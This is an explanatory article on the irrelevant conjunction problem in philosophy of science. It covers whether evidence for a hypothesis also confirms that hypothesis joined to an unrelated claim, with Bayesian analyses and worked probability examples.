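# The irrelevant conjunction problem: whether evidence for one claim supports a bundle of claims

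## What is the irrelevant conjunction problem?

The irrelevant conjunction problem, or tacking problem, is a puzzle in the philosophy of science about what evidence supports. On several well-known theories of evidence, an observation that supports a hypothesis also supports that hypothesis joined to an unrelated claim. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the theories or a harmless consequence of them.

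Fitelson (2002), in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction*, takes an example from astronomy. Newton's theory of universal gravitation, together with what astronomers already knew about Halley's comet, implied that the comet would return in 1758. It did, and its return confirmed Newton's theory. The conjunction of Newton's theory and Coulomb's law, which describes the force between electric charges, implies the return just as firmly as Newton's theory alone does, because it includes Newton's theory. But most people want to say that the return did not confirm the conjunction, since a comet's orbit has no obvious bearing on electric charge.

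The example with Coulomb's law can seem less troubling than it is because the law is accepted physics. Sprenger (2020), in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, instead combines Einstein's general theory of relativity with the claim that the moon consists of green cheese. The evidence is the bending of starlight that Arthur Eddington observed during the solar eclipse of 1919. If this evidence confirms the combined claim, then the claim about cheese has become part of a confirmed theory without anyone testing it.

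From here on, E stands for the evidence, H for the hypothesis it bears on, and X for the further claim that someone adds to H. The bundle is the single claim "H and X", written H∧X.

### Confirmation by successful prediction

The problem first arose for a simple and attractive idea: a theory earns support when its predictions come true. Philosophers call this the hypothetico-deductive account of confirmation. In Sprenger's version, E confirms H relative to background knowledge K when three conditions hold:

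- H and K are consistent with each other;
- H and K together entail E;
- K does not entail E without H.

The last condition prevents a result from counting as support for a hypothesis if people could have worked out the result without that hypothesis. For the comet, K would include the records of its earlier appearances.

Two lines are enough to bring in any X at all:

1. H and K together entail E.
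2. Therefore H, X and K together entail E, because an extra premise never makes a valid argument invalid.

Logicians call the property behind the second line monotonicity. The other two conditions also hold, since K alone still does not entail E, and the bundle is consistent with K as long as X does not contradict H and K. So E confirms the bundle. The argument does not depend on what X is about, so it can be repeated with further claims. After Coulomb's law, one could add a claim about the price of tea and then another about the moon, and the comet would still confirm the bundle.

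It does not follow that E confirms X. Coulomb's law alone does not entail that a comet will appear, so on this account the comet does not support it. Some philosophers think this makes the result tolerable, and others have tried to repair the definition. The philosopher Larry Laudan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation*, doubted that any serious twentieth-century methodologist held the simple account without important qualifications. Still, the account captures how people commonly talk about evidence ("the theory predicted this, and it happened"), so a qualification that keeps the good cases and excludes cases like the cheese example would be useful.

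### From Hempel to the Bayesians

The modern discussion goes back to Carl Hempel's *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* (1945), in which he asked what general rules any definition of confirmation should obey. One candidate, which he called the special consequence condition, was that evidence for a claim is also evidence for everything that follows from the claim. Another, the converse consequence condition, was that evidence for a claim is also evidence for any stronger claim that entails it. Confirmation by successful prediction satisfies this second condition, since a stronger theory makes all the predictions of a weaker one.

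Hempel showed that these rules, though each has some appeal, together imply that every observation confirms every hypothesis, given only the modest assumption that an observation confirms whatever it entails. For example, the report "a is a raven" entails itself, so it confirms itself. By the converse consequence condition, it also confirms the stronger sentence "a is a raven, and Hooke's law holds". That sentence entails Hooke's law, which is about springs, so by the special consequence condition the raven report confirms Hooke's law. The same steps work for any observation and any hypothesis.

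Hempel kept the special consequence condition and gave up its converse. He admitted that evidence sometimes supports a stronger theory, as when findings that confirm Galileo's law of falling bodies or Kepler's laws of planetary motion also support Newton's law of gravitation. But in those cases, he argued, the weaker law is essentially an instance of the stronger one, a connection that Hooke's law and the raven lack.

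In a footnote, Hempel discussed a 1941 paper by William Barrett, who drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same case. Barrett imagined a sentence C that abbreviates "A and B", and an observation that confirms A but is irrelevant to B. He reasoned that the observation also confirms C, and concluded that evidence for a sentence need not be evidence for all its consequences. Hempel thought the step from A to C was unjustified and saw every reason to keep the special consequence condition. Most later writers who use probability would side with Barrett on this case.

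In *Raven Paradox*, Lipton traces a version of the problem to Nelson Goodman and gives a medical example: an observation may support a hypothesis about childbed fever without supporting the conjunction of that hypothesis and an unrelated one, even though the conjunction entails the observation. Imre Lakatos also encountered the problem, which he called the "tacking paradox", while working out when a change of theory counts as scientific progress. His answer depended partly on whether the new theory predicts more than the old one. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he conceded that by this standard a scientist could make progress by adding completely disconnected minor hypotheses to a theory. He thought the only solution was to require a closer connection between the parts than "and", which he regarded as a kind of simplicity requirement.

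By 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour had turned the complaint into a general attack on hypothetico-deductive confirmation. According to Waters, in *Relevance Logic Brings Hope to Hypothetico-Deductivism*, Glymour held that the approach is hopeless because no version of it in classical logic ensures that evidence is relevant to the theory.

Bayesians also face the problem, though not in every case. On their account E confirms H when E raises the probability of H, and E can do this without raising the probability of a bundle that contains H, for example when E counts heavily against X. But Fitelson pointed out that the problem arises whenever H entails E, as in the comet case. He also proved that it arises when H does not entail E, provided X is irrelevant in a precise probabilistic sense. John Earman and Roger Rosenkrantz had already offered Bayesian treatments in the 1990s. Fitelson objected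 that Earman's never mentioned the irrelevance of X, which had made the cases look bad in the first place, and that Rosenkrantz's relied on an odd notion of relevance. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) returned to Fitelson's own solution in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, and much of the later debate starts from that paper.

### Probability before and after the evidence

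That debate requires a little probability theory, which a medical test can illustrate. Suppose a doctor sees a patient who may have an infection. H is the claim that the patient has it. Before any test, the doctor gives H a probability of 0.5. This is the prior probability of H, written P(H).

The doctor then runs a test, and the result is positive. This result is the evidence, E. The test comes back positive for 90 per cent of infected patients and 30 per cent of uninfected patients. These figures are likelihoods, meaning probabilities of the evidence assuming a particular hypothesis is true. The vertical bar means "given", so P(E|H) = 0.9 and P(E|not-H) = 0.3.

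What the doctor wants to know is the posterior probability, P(H|E), which is the probability of infection given the positive test. People often mistake it for the likelihood P(E|H), but "how often do infected patients test positive?" and "how often are positive patients infected?" are different questions with different answers. Bayes' theorem links them:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

The theorem follows from two ways of calculating the probability that H and E are both true. The first multiplies the chance of infection by the chance that an infected patient tests positive, which gives P(H) × P(E|H). The second multiplies the chance of a positive test by the chance that a patient who tests positive is infected, which gives P(E) × P(H|E). The two products must be equal, and dividing both by P(E) gives the theorem.

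The last term needed is P(E), the overall chance of a positive result. Positives come from infected patients (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45) and from uninfected ones (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15), for a total of 0.6. So the posterior probability of H is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, up from 0.5 before the test.

### Two meanings of "confirm"

A doctor and a Bayesian can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a test confirmed that a patient has an infection, because they use "confirm" differently. The doctor might say "not yet", because a one-in-four chance of being wrong is too high, while the Bayesian would say yes, because the test raised the probability of infection.

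Salmon's *Confirmation and Relevance* illustrates the two meanings of "confirm" with the special theory of relativity. Someone who says that experiments have confirmed the theory may mean that it is now close to certain, or only that a particular observation, such as one about the lifetimes of particles called mesons, has made it better founded than it was. Rudolf Carnap distinguished these as "firmness" and "increase of firmness" in his 1962 preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, where he acknowledged that the first edition (1950) had mixed the two.

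Firmness and increase in firmness do not always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a very rare disease, where a positive test raises the probability of illness but leaves it low. If one patient in a hundred had the disease, a positive result on the test above would raise the probability from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. A hypothesis that is already nearly certain stays nearly certain when someone learns an irrelevant fact, even though that fact does not increase its firmness.

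Hempel's special consequence condition is correct if confirming a claim means making it highly probable, since a claim can never be more probable than something that follows from it. The condition fails if confirming a claim means raising its probability. Earman and Salmon, in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrate the failure with a chess tournament, adapting an example of Carnap's. Ten players have equal chances of winning. The five from out of town are three women, all seniors, and two men. The five locals are two women, both juniors, and three men, two of them seniors.

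Evidence can confirm a claim while counting against one of its consequences. Suppose we learn that a woman has won. The probability that the winner is from out of town rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because three of the five women are from out of town. That claim entails the weaker claim that the winner is from out of town or a senior. Seven of the ten players fit the weaker claim, but only three of the five women do, so its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

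From here on, "confirms" always means "raises the probability of", by however little. It never means "proves" or "makes probable".

### Adding an unrelated claim

In the patient example, let X be the claim that the patient has blood group O, and suppose that 40 per cent of patients do, so X has a prior of 0.4. The example assumes that group O is as common among infected patients as among the rest and does not affect how the test performs, although real blood groups are linked to some infections.

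The easiest way to see what happens is to imagine 1,000 such patients and count.

| | All patients | Patients who test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, group O | 200 | 180 |
| Infected, other group | 300 | 270 |
| Not infected, group O | 200 | 60 |
| Not infected, other group | 300 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

The bundle H∧X is the claim that the patient has the infection and has blood group O. Before the test, it is true of 200 patients in 1,000, a probability of 0.2. Among those who test positive, it is true of 180 in 600, a probability of 0.3. A positive result confirms the bundle because it raises its probability by half, even though the bundle is still more likely false than true.

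Blood group O is found in 400 of the 1,000 patients. Among the 600 who test positive, 180 + 60 = 240 have it. Both fractions are 0.4.

| Claim | Before the test | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| H: infection | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| X: blood group O | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| H∧X: infection and blood group O | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Infection does not entail a positive result here, since one infected patient in ten tests negative. The problem therefore arises even when the theory does not entail the prediction, unlike in the comet case. Nobody has examined the patient's blood group, and the test does not change the probability that the patient has a particular one. The question is why a positive result should count as evidence for a claim that is partly about blood group.

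## Why is the bundle confirmed, and does the added claim gain anything?

A positive test rules out the patients who tested negative. In the example, this leaves 600 of the 1,000 patients, so each remaining patient's share of the probability rises from 1/1,000 to 1/600. A claim becomes more probable if the result rules out a smaller share of the patients who fit the claim than of the whole group. Here it rules out 40% of the whole group but only 10% of the infected patients with blood group O (20 of 200), so the bundle becomes more probable.

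The proofs below make this general. They hold relative to background knowledge K, which the formulas omit to save space.

### When the hypothesis entails the evidence

In the comet case H entails E, so P(E|H) = 1. The bundle includes H, so it entails E too, and P(E|H∧X) = 1. Bayes' theorem applied to the bundle gives:

P(H∧X|E) = P(E|H∧X) × P(H∧X) / P(E) = P(H∧X) / P(E)

If P(E) is below 1, dividing by it makes the result larger than P(H∧X), so E confirms the bundle. The proof needs only two assumptions: that the bundle had some chance of being true, and that E was not already certain. (Evidence that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything, a separate difficulty that Bayesians call the problem of old evidence.)

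Suppose astronomers had given the comet's return a probability of 0.4. Its return then multiplies the probability of every claim that entails it by 1/0.4, or 2.5. Newton's theory entails the return, and so does Newton's theory plus a claim about green cheese. If the theory alone started at 0.3, it rises to 0.75. If the theory plus the cheese claim started at one in a million, it rises to 2.5 in a million. The proof does not require X to be unrelated to H.

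### Full independence

Most evidence is not entailed by H, and in those cases it matters how X is related to H and E. Fitelson defined irrelevance in terms of probabilistic independence. Two claims are independent when the probability that both are true equals the product of their separate probabilities. Full independence means that X is independent of H, of E, and of H∧E.

The proof that E confirms the bundle then takes four steps:

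1. By definition, P(H∧X|E) = P(H∧E∧X) / P(E).
2. X is independent of H∧E, so this equals P(X) × P(H∧E) / P(E), which is P(X) × P(H|E).
3. E confirms H, so this is greater than P(X) × P(H).
4. X is independent of H, so P(X) × P(H) = P(H∧X).

The probability that the patient is infected and has blood group O rises from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 before the test to 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 after it.

The proof requires X to be independent of H∧E as well as of H and E separately. Suppose a different test is used in a population where half the patients have group O and half are infected, with no connection between the two. The test is perfect in patients with other blood groups, but in patients with group O it comes back positive for a quarter of the infected and three-quarters of the uninfected. Half the patients in each blood group test positive, so blood group is independent of the result as well as of infection.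 A positive result raises the probability of infection from 1/2 to 5/8. But the probability that the patient is infected and has group O falls from 1/4 to 1/8, because the test misses most such patients.

### Conditional irrelevance

Hawthorne and Fitelson thought full independence was stronger than the problem called for. In the comet case, what makes Coulomb's law look like a free rider is that adding it to Newton's theory does not change what the theory predicts about the comet. Their condition captures just this:

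P(E|H∧X) = P(E|H)

In words, once H is given, adding X does not change the probability of E. When H entails E, as in the comet case, both sides equal 1, so the condition holds. It also holds in the patient example, where nine in ten infected patients test positive whatever their blood group.

Bayes' theorem again gives the result. Under conditional irrelevance, P(E|H) can replace P(E|H∧X):

P(H∧X|E) = P(H∧X) × P(E|H) / P(E)

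The fraction P(E|H) / P(E) is also the factor by which E multiplies the probability of H alone. If E confirms H, that factor is greater than 1, so E confirms the bundle too. In the patient example, the factor is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for both H and the bundle.

Writing P(H∧X) as P(X|H) × P(H) turns the same equation into a form that is easier to use:

**P(H∧X|E) = P(X|H) × P(H|E)**

In this product identity, E can change the probability of H but not P(X|H), so the probability of the bundle cannot exceed P(X|H). If 40 per cent of infected patients have group O, testing for infection cannot raise the bundle's probability above 0.4, even if the tests make infection certain.

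Full independence implies conditional irrelevance. If H, E and X are fully independ
of one another in the required sense, P(H∧E∧X) = P(H∧E) × P(X) and P(H∧X) = P(H) × P(X). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(X) and leaves P(E|H∧X) = P(E|H). The reverse does not hold, because conditional irrelevance allows H and X to be connected. Hawthorne and Fitelson showed this with coin tosses. In a version of their example, H is the claim that a coin has heads on both sides, with a prior of 0.5, and the alternative is that the coin is fair. E is heads on the first toss and X is heads on the second. Given H, both tosses are certain to land heads, so X does not change the probability of E. But X is not independent of H, since its probability is 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair.

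Conditional irrelevance is not necessary for E to confirm the bundle. By Bayes' theorem, E confirms the bundle exactly when P(E|H∧X) is greater than P(E). If the test worked somewhat less well in infected patients with group O, a positive result would still confirm the bundle as long as more than 60 per cent of those patients tested positive.

### What happens to the added claim

Under full independence, E does not change the probability of X, because the definition requires X and E to be independent. Under conditional irrelevance alone, E can raise or lower the probability of X.

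In the coin example, the probability of X, heads on the second toss, rises. Before any toss, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3/4. Heads on the first toss raises the probability of H, that the coin is double-headed, to 2/3, so the probability of X becomes 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Here H guarantees X, so the bundle is equivalent to H, but the probability of X can rise without that guarantee. If H were instead the claim that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads on the first toss would raise the probability of X from 0.70 to about 0.76.

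The probability of X can also fall. In the infection test, X could be the claim that the patient is vaccinated. If 20 per cent of infected patients and 60 per cent of uninfected patients are vaccinated, and vaccination does not affect how the test performs, a positive result raises the probability of the bundle, "infected and vaccinated", from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. But the probability that the patient is vaccinated drops from 0.4 to 0.3, because the result makes infection more likely and infected patients are less likely than uninfected patients to be vaccinated.

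In both cases E affects X only by way of H. More exactly, E and X are independent given H, and also independent given not-H. Under that assumption the change in X has a simple formula:

P(X|E) − P(X) = [P(X|H) − P(X|not-H)] × [P(H|E) − P(H)]

For the vaccinated patient, the probability of X changes by (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.25 = −0.1. For the coin, it rises by (1 − 0.5) × 1/6 = 1/12, from 3/4 to 5/6. When H and X are unrelated, the first bracket is zero, so the probability of X doesn't change.

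Conditional irrelevance applies only when H is true, so E can still affect the probability of X through the cases where H is false. In the blood group example, suppose that false positives occur only in people with group O. The test still comes back positive for 30 per cent of uninfected patients, or 150 of the 500, but all 150 now have group O. Among the 600 positives, 180 + 150 = 330 have group O, so the probability of X rises from 0.4 to 0.55. If false positives occurred only in the other blood groups, it would fall to 0.3. The infected patients' results are the same in both cases, so the probability of the bundle rises from 0.2 to 0.3 either way.

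| Case | H | X | H∧X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood group O, no connection with the test | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Blood group O, all false positives in group O | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.4 → 0.55 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Blood group O, no false positives in group O | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Vaccinated | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.15 |
| Second toss lands heads | 1/2 → 2/3 | 3/4 → 5/6 | 1/2 → 2/3 |

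The three rows about blood group have the same figures for H and for the bundle, but each has a different outcome for X. Someone who knew only that the bundle's probability had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 could not tell whether the evidence supported X, counted against it or had no bearing on it.

### Hempel's two conditions

Evidence that supports a whole need not support its parts. Hempel thought it must, and defended this special consequence condition roughly on the grounds that a consequence of a hypothesis only asserts some or all of what the hypothesis already asserts. In his argument about the raven and Hooke's law, the converse consequence condition implies that the observation supports the bundle, and the special consequence condition then implies that it supports Hooke's law.

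Probability-raising violates the special consequence condition, as the chess tournament showed, so evidence can confirm a bundle without confirming each claim in it. Suppose that object a has a 0.1 chance of being a raven, that Hooke's law has a probability of 0.9, and that the two are independent. The report that a is a raven then raises the probability of the bundle from 0.09 to 0.9 but leaves the probability of Hooke's law at 0.9.

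Probability-raising also violates the converse consequence condition. This is easy to overlook because the condition holds whenever the hypothesis entails the evidence. If someone draws a card and reports that it is a spade, the report raises the probability that the card is black from 1/2 to 1. The claim that the card is a club is stronger, since every club is black, but the report reduces its probability to zero.

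This second violation is fortunate, because the converse consequence condition leads to absurdity even without the special consequence condition. *The Converse Consequence Condition and Hempelian Qualitative Confirmation* (1999) derives the same absurdity, that any evidence confirms any hypothesis, from the converse condition and the modest assumption that evidence confirms whatever it entails. One short derivation uses the disjunction "E or H", where E is any evidence and H is any hypothesis. E entails "E or H", so E confirms "E or H". H also entails "E or H", so by the converse consequence condition E confirms H.

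*The rehabilitation of deductive reasoning* argues for reviving the special consequence condition, which most recent writers reject. Anyone who revives it has to define confirmation as something other than raising probability, since the raven example shows by arithmetic that probability-raising does not satisfy the condition.

Evidence that supports a claim can leave the probability of its consequences unchanged, or even lower it sharply. Yablo and Fitelson give an example of each in *When Confirmation Transmits*. Learning that a card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. In the second example, the evidence raises the probability of a claim from 1 per cent to 50 per cent but lowers the probability of one of its consequences from about 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. The consequence could hardly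 have fallen further, since a claim can never be more probable than its consequence.

### When support does reach the added claim

Since support sometimes passes to a consequence and sometimes does not, the useful question is what decides it. Yablo and Fitelson credit Kotzen's *Dragging and Confirming* (2012) with one sufficient condition. Applied to a bundle, it is that the bundle is more probable after the evidence than X was before it:

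P(H∧X|E) > P(X)

X follows from the bundle, so after the evidence X must be at least as probable as the bundle. If the bundle's new probability is higher than X's old probability, X's probability must have risen too.

Under conditional irrelevance, the product identity means that dragging requires P(X|H) × P(H|E) to exceed P(X). If X is independent of H, P(X|H) equals P(X), and multiplying it by a probability cannot make it larger. So an unrelated claim is never dragged, however strong the evidence for H.

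Evidence can raise the probability of an added claim that is related to the original one. In the coin example, the added claim X, that the next toss lands heads, starts at 3/4. After two heads in a row, the probability of a double-headed coin is 0.8, and so is the probability of the bundle "double-headed, and the next toss lands heads". Because X is at least as probable as the bundle, its probability has to rise above 3/4, and it reaches 0.9. This dragging is not necessary for X to gain support, since X also rises after one head, when the bundle reaches only 2/3.

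Yablo and Fitelson also found a necessary and sufficient condition. For a bundle, X can be true with H or without H, so the change in the probability of X is the change for "X and H" plus the change for "X without H". E confirms X exactly when the probability of the bundle rises by more than any fall in the probability of "X without H".

For the vaccinated patient, the bundle gains 0.05. The probability that the patient is vaccinated and uninfected falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so the loss is three times the gain. For the patient with blood group O, the bundle gains 0.1 and "group O and uninfected" loses 0.1. When the added claim X is irrelevant, as blood group is here, the evidence shifts probability between two ways for X to be true, and the total for X does not change.

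Roche and Shogenji point out in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* that E may not support X even if E supports H and H supports X. For example, being an academic philosopher makes someone more likely to have a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes someone more likely to be well paid, but it does not follow that being an academic philosopher makes someone more likely to be well paid. Support does carry over from E to X if H "screens off" E from X, which means that once we know whether H is true, E has no further bearing on X. The earlier formula for the change in X assumes this. The assumption fails for the philosophers because their choice of career affects their pay apart from any effect it has on their qualifications. A weaker condition is enough, namely that any further bearing E has on X is not negative.

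The two meanings of "confirm" give different results in an example that Roche and Shogenji adapt from Fred Dretske. A visitor to a zoo sees an animal that looks like a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. Suppose the visitor starts out 90 per cent sure that the pen holds a zebra, with a 1 per cent chance of a painted mule and a 9 per cent chance of some animal without stripes. Seeing stripes raises the probability of "zebra" to about 98.9 per cent. It also raises the probability of "painted mule" slightly, to about 1.1 per cent, because a painted mule would have stripes too. The claim that the animal is not a painted mule is therefore still very probable, but slightly less so than before.

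McLoone (2023), in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, argues that evidence for one consequence of a theory does not support its other consequences just because they belong to the same theory. It can support them when the theory and its consequences stand in certain relations of probabilistic dependence and independence. One of McLoone's examples is Johannes Kepler, who used data about the orbit of Mars to justify a claim about the orbit of the Earth. The two planets plausibly move as they do for a common reason, so we can learn about one by studying the other. Comets and electric charges lack such a link, and joining Newton's theory to Coulomb's law does not create one.

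### Two supported claims with an unsupported conjunction

Evidence that supports a conjunction may not support each of its parts. The reverse inference also fails, because E can confirm each of two claims without confirming their conjunction. Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, gives the example of a card that turns out to be red. Learning this raises the probability that the card is a heart from 1/4 to 1/2, and does the same for a diamond, but the card cannot be both, so the probability of the conjunction stays at 0.

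The failure can also occur when the two claims are compatible. Suppose two dice are rolled. The claims that the first shows a six and that the second shows a six are independent, and each has a probability of 1/6. If a friend reports that exactly one die shows a six, the probability of each claim rises to 1/2, but the probability of their conjunction drops from 1/36 to zero. Koscholke notes that Wesley Salmon found a condition that excludes such cases, which is that the two claims must be independent both before and after the evidence. The friend's report violates this condition because it rules out two sixes. Another condition, which goes back to Hans Reichenbach, is that the two claims are independent given E and also given not-E, as two symptoms of one disease might be given its presence or absence.

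Koscholke's own condition is stranger. If E confirms each of two claims, and also confirms that both are false, then E must confirm their conjunction. The proof starts from the rule for "or":

P(H₁ or H₂) = P(H₁) + P(H₂) − P(H₁∧H₂)

The same rule holds after the evidence, so the changes obey it too. Rearranged, it gives:

change in H₁∧H₂ = change in H₁ + change in H₂ − change in (H₁ or H₂)

The first two changes are positive because E confirms each claim. If E makes it more likely that both are false, then it makes "H₁ or H₂" less likely, so the last change is negative. Subtracting a negative number adds to the total, so the probability of the conjunction must rise.

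Koscholke illustrates this with an urn of ten balls, five of them blue. Three of the blue balls are small and clean, and the other two are big and dirty. Of the five red balls, two are small and dirty, two are big and clean, and one is big and dirty. Learning that a ball is blue has these effects:

| Claim | Before | After learning the ball is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 0.6 |
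| Neither small nor clean | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both small and clean | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Salmon described a medical case with the same structure, in which test results make viral and bacterial pneumonia each more likely, but make it less likely that the patient has pneumonia at all. He found this shocking. Koscholke adds that the results must also make it more likely that the patient has both kinds at once.

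To see how often this happens, Koscholke randomly generated 10 million probability distributions over two hypotheses and a piece of evidence. The evidence confirmed each hypothesis and also confirmed that both were false in about 2.5 per cent of all the distributions, and in about 10 per cent of those where it confirmed each hypothesis. The better-known Simpson's paradox, in which evidence supports a hypothesis within each of two subgroups but not overall, appeared in about 0.83 per cent of all the distributions. Because the distributions were random, these figures are a poor guide to how often scientists run into such evidence, but they show that the effect does not require very finely tuned probabilities.

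Koscholke finds it hard to see why evidence that two claims are both false should help to confirm that they are both true. The urn suggests an explanation. Every blue ball is either both small and clean or neither, so learning that a ball is blue rules out the mixed cases and makes both "both" and "neither" more probable. The mixed cases must also lose probability to "both" and "neither" whenever Koscholke's condition and the separate confirmations hold, because "at least one" becomes less probable while "both" becomes more probable, and the difference between them is the probability of a mixed case.

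### A supported conjunction of two undermined claims

*How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses* (Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers, 2009) goes further, proving that evidence can support the conjunction of two hypotheses even when it counts against each of them. In the paper's example, a researcher named Alan Author asks for funding on the grounds that new evidence supports the conjunction of two popular hypotheses. A reviewer replies that he must have miscalculated, because the evidence is well known to count against each hypothesis, but the proof shows that Author's claim may be correct.

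An urn that satisfies their conditions holds eleven balls. Four have both a star and a circle on them, two have only a star, two have only a circle, and three are plain. Two of the balls with both marks and two of the plain ones are red, and the rest are not. When someone draws a ball at random, the probability of a star is 6/11, or about 0.55, and the probability of a circle is the same. The probability of both is 4/11, or about 0.36. If the ball turns out to be red, the probabilities of a star and of a circle each fall to 0.5, but the probability of both rises to 0.5, because two of the four red balls have both marks and the other two have neither.

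Once again the evidence has removed the mixed cases. It does not have to remove all of them, and Atkinson and colleagues work out how many can remain before the effect disappears. Karl Popper had earlier raised the possibility, in a passage that *Bayesian confirmation theory* quotes, that a statement might support a conjunction while being independent of each part or even undermining each part. Koscholke observes that the effect is Salmon's pneumonia case in another form. If we replace each claim with its denial, evidence that undermines two claims but supports their conjunction becomes evidence that supports two claims but undermines the claim that at least one of them is true.

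Atkinson and colleagues suspect that facts like these help to explain a common error about probability. They describe a roulette wheel with the numbers 1 to 10 and a clue that the winning number is prime. One gambler bets on 2, 3, 4, 5 or 9, and another on 3, 5, 6, 7 or 8. The clue raises each gambler's chance from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of 0.25. Only 3 and 5 are in both bets, and the chance that one of them wins rises from 1/5 to 1/2, a gain of 0.3. Atkinson and colleagues expect that many people, asked which of the three is most probable, would choose "3 or 5", although it is the least probable. On their account, these people would be choosing the claim whose probability rose the most. They propose this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

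Neither of these reversals can happen to a bundle whose added claim is conditionally irrelevant. In Koscholke's cases, the evidence raises the probability of each claim given the other, but here it does not change the probability of X given H. Alan Author's effect is impossible because, by the product identity, the bundle's probability is P(X|H) times the probability of H both before and after the evidence, so evidence that lowers the probability of H also lowers that of the bundle.

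## Is the bundle confirmed less than the hypothesis alone?

The standard Bayesian reply to the problem is that E does confirm the bundle, but less than it confirms H. For example, a positive test supports "infected, with blood group O", but less than it supports "infected". On this reply, as Brössel describes it in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, people feel that the bundle gets no support at all because the support is so slight that they overlook it. Whether the reply works depends on how we measure support, and Bayesians have never agreed on a measure.

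### Why comparing final probabilities will not do

A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, so H is always at least as probable as the bundle. This is true before E is observed, and it would be true even after evidence against both, so it doesn't show that E confirms H more than it confirms the bundle.

Hawthorne and Fitelson add that if we rank claims by their final probability, a claim that E undermines can rank above one that E supports. In the earlier rare-disease case, a positive result lowers the probability that the patient is free of infection, but only from 99 to about 97 per cent. If "confirms more" meant "leaves more probable", the positive result would confirm the absence of infection far more than it confirms infection. Fitelson credits Karl Popper with making an early and forceful version of this argument in 1954.

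### Three measures of support

A better measure compares the probability of a claim after the evidence with its probability before. The three most common ones are:

- the difference measure, d = P(H|E) − P(H);
- the ratio measure, r = P(H|E) / P(H), which by Bayes' theorem equals P(E|H) / P(E);
- the likelihood-ratio measure, l = P(E|H) / P(E|not-H).

When E has no bearing on H, d is 0 and the other two measures are 1. The likelihood-ratio measure can also be calculated from the prior and posterior, because it is the factor by which E multiplies the odds of H. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. In the infection example, the odds go from 1 (0.5 divided by 0.5) to 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25), so l is 3. Dividing the two likelihoods, 0.9 by 0.3, gives the same answer.

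For the bundle, P(E|H∧X) is still 0.9. Out of 1,000 patients, 800 do not fit the bundle, and 420 of those test positive, a share of 0.525. So l is 0.9 / 0.525, or about 1.71.

| Claim | Before | After | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H: infection | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| H∧X: infection and blood group O | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | about 1.71 |

On d and l the bundle gets less support than H. On r it gets exactly as much.

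### From Earman to Hawthorne and Fitelson

Earman's 1992 argument used d and covered only cases where H entails E. In those cases E multiplies the probabilities of H and of the bundle by the same factor, so the bundle gains less because its probability starts lower. With the earlier figures for the comet, the probability of Newton's theory rises by 0.45, while that of Newton's theory plus the green cheese claim rises by 1.5 in a million.

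An example illustrates Fitelson's complaint that Earman never mentioned irrelevance. Suppose Newton's theory gives a probability of 0.9 to X, the claim that the comet will come back again about 76 years later. X is clearly relevant to the theory, yet adding it still cuts the gain from 0.45 to 0.405. Earman's theorem therefore cannot explain what is wrong with the cheese in particular, because any addition that H does not already guarantee lowers the gain.

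Rosenkrantz (1994) found it equally unpalatable to say that a successful prediction does not confirm H at all and to say that it confirms the bundle as strongly as it confirms H. The right degree of support should lie between these extremes and depend on how compatible X is with H. Rosenkrantz derived this from a more exact version of Earman's result, in which the bundle's gain equals P(X|H) times H's gain.

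Fitelson found two faults in this argument. First, the formula works for d but not for l, and Rosenkrantz had admitted in 1981 that he knew of no compelling reason to prefer one to the other. Second, the only condition in the argument that could represent irrelevance is that P(X|H) is below 1. If H raises the probability of X from 0.1 to 0.9, that condition holds even though H is highly relevant to X. The condition also leaves out E.

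Fitelson's 2002 theorem makes irrelevance an explicit assumption by requiring X to be fully independent. Under that assumption, if E confirms H and X is not already certain, then E confirms the bundle less than it confirms H on both d and l. The theorem also covers evidence that H makes likely but does not entail, such as a positive test. Fitelson reports that it holds on every measure then in use in the philosophical literature except r.

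In 2004 Hawthorne and Fitelson replaced full independence with conditional irrelevance, the requirement that P(E|H∧X) = P(E|H). This extends the result to cases like the vaccinated patient, where X is connected with H but makes no difference to the test. The only other requirement is that P(X|H) be below 1. The double-headed coin case doesn't meet this requirement, because H guarantees that the next toss lands heads, so the bundle is confirmed exactly as much as H.

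Whenever H entails E, every X satisfies the weaker condition of conditional irrelevance, including the claim that the comet will come back again. So in the comet example, the 2004 theorem applies equally to relevant and irrelevant additions. Fitelson had raised this objection against Earman, and the 2002 version avoided it. One can reply that X only needs to be irrelevant to this evidence once H is given, and that a later return of the comet is irrelevant in that sense. But that sense is narrower than the one people had in mind when they first found the cheese example absurd.

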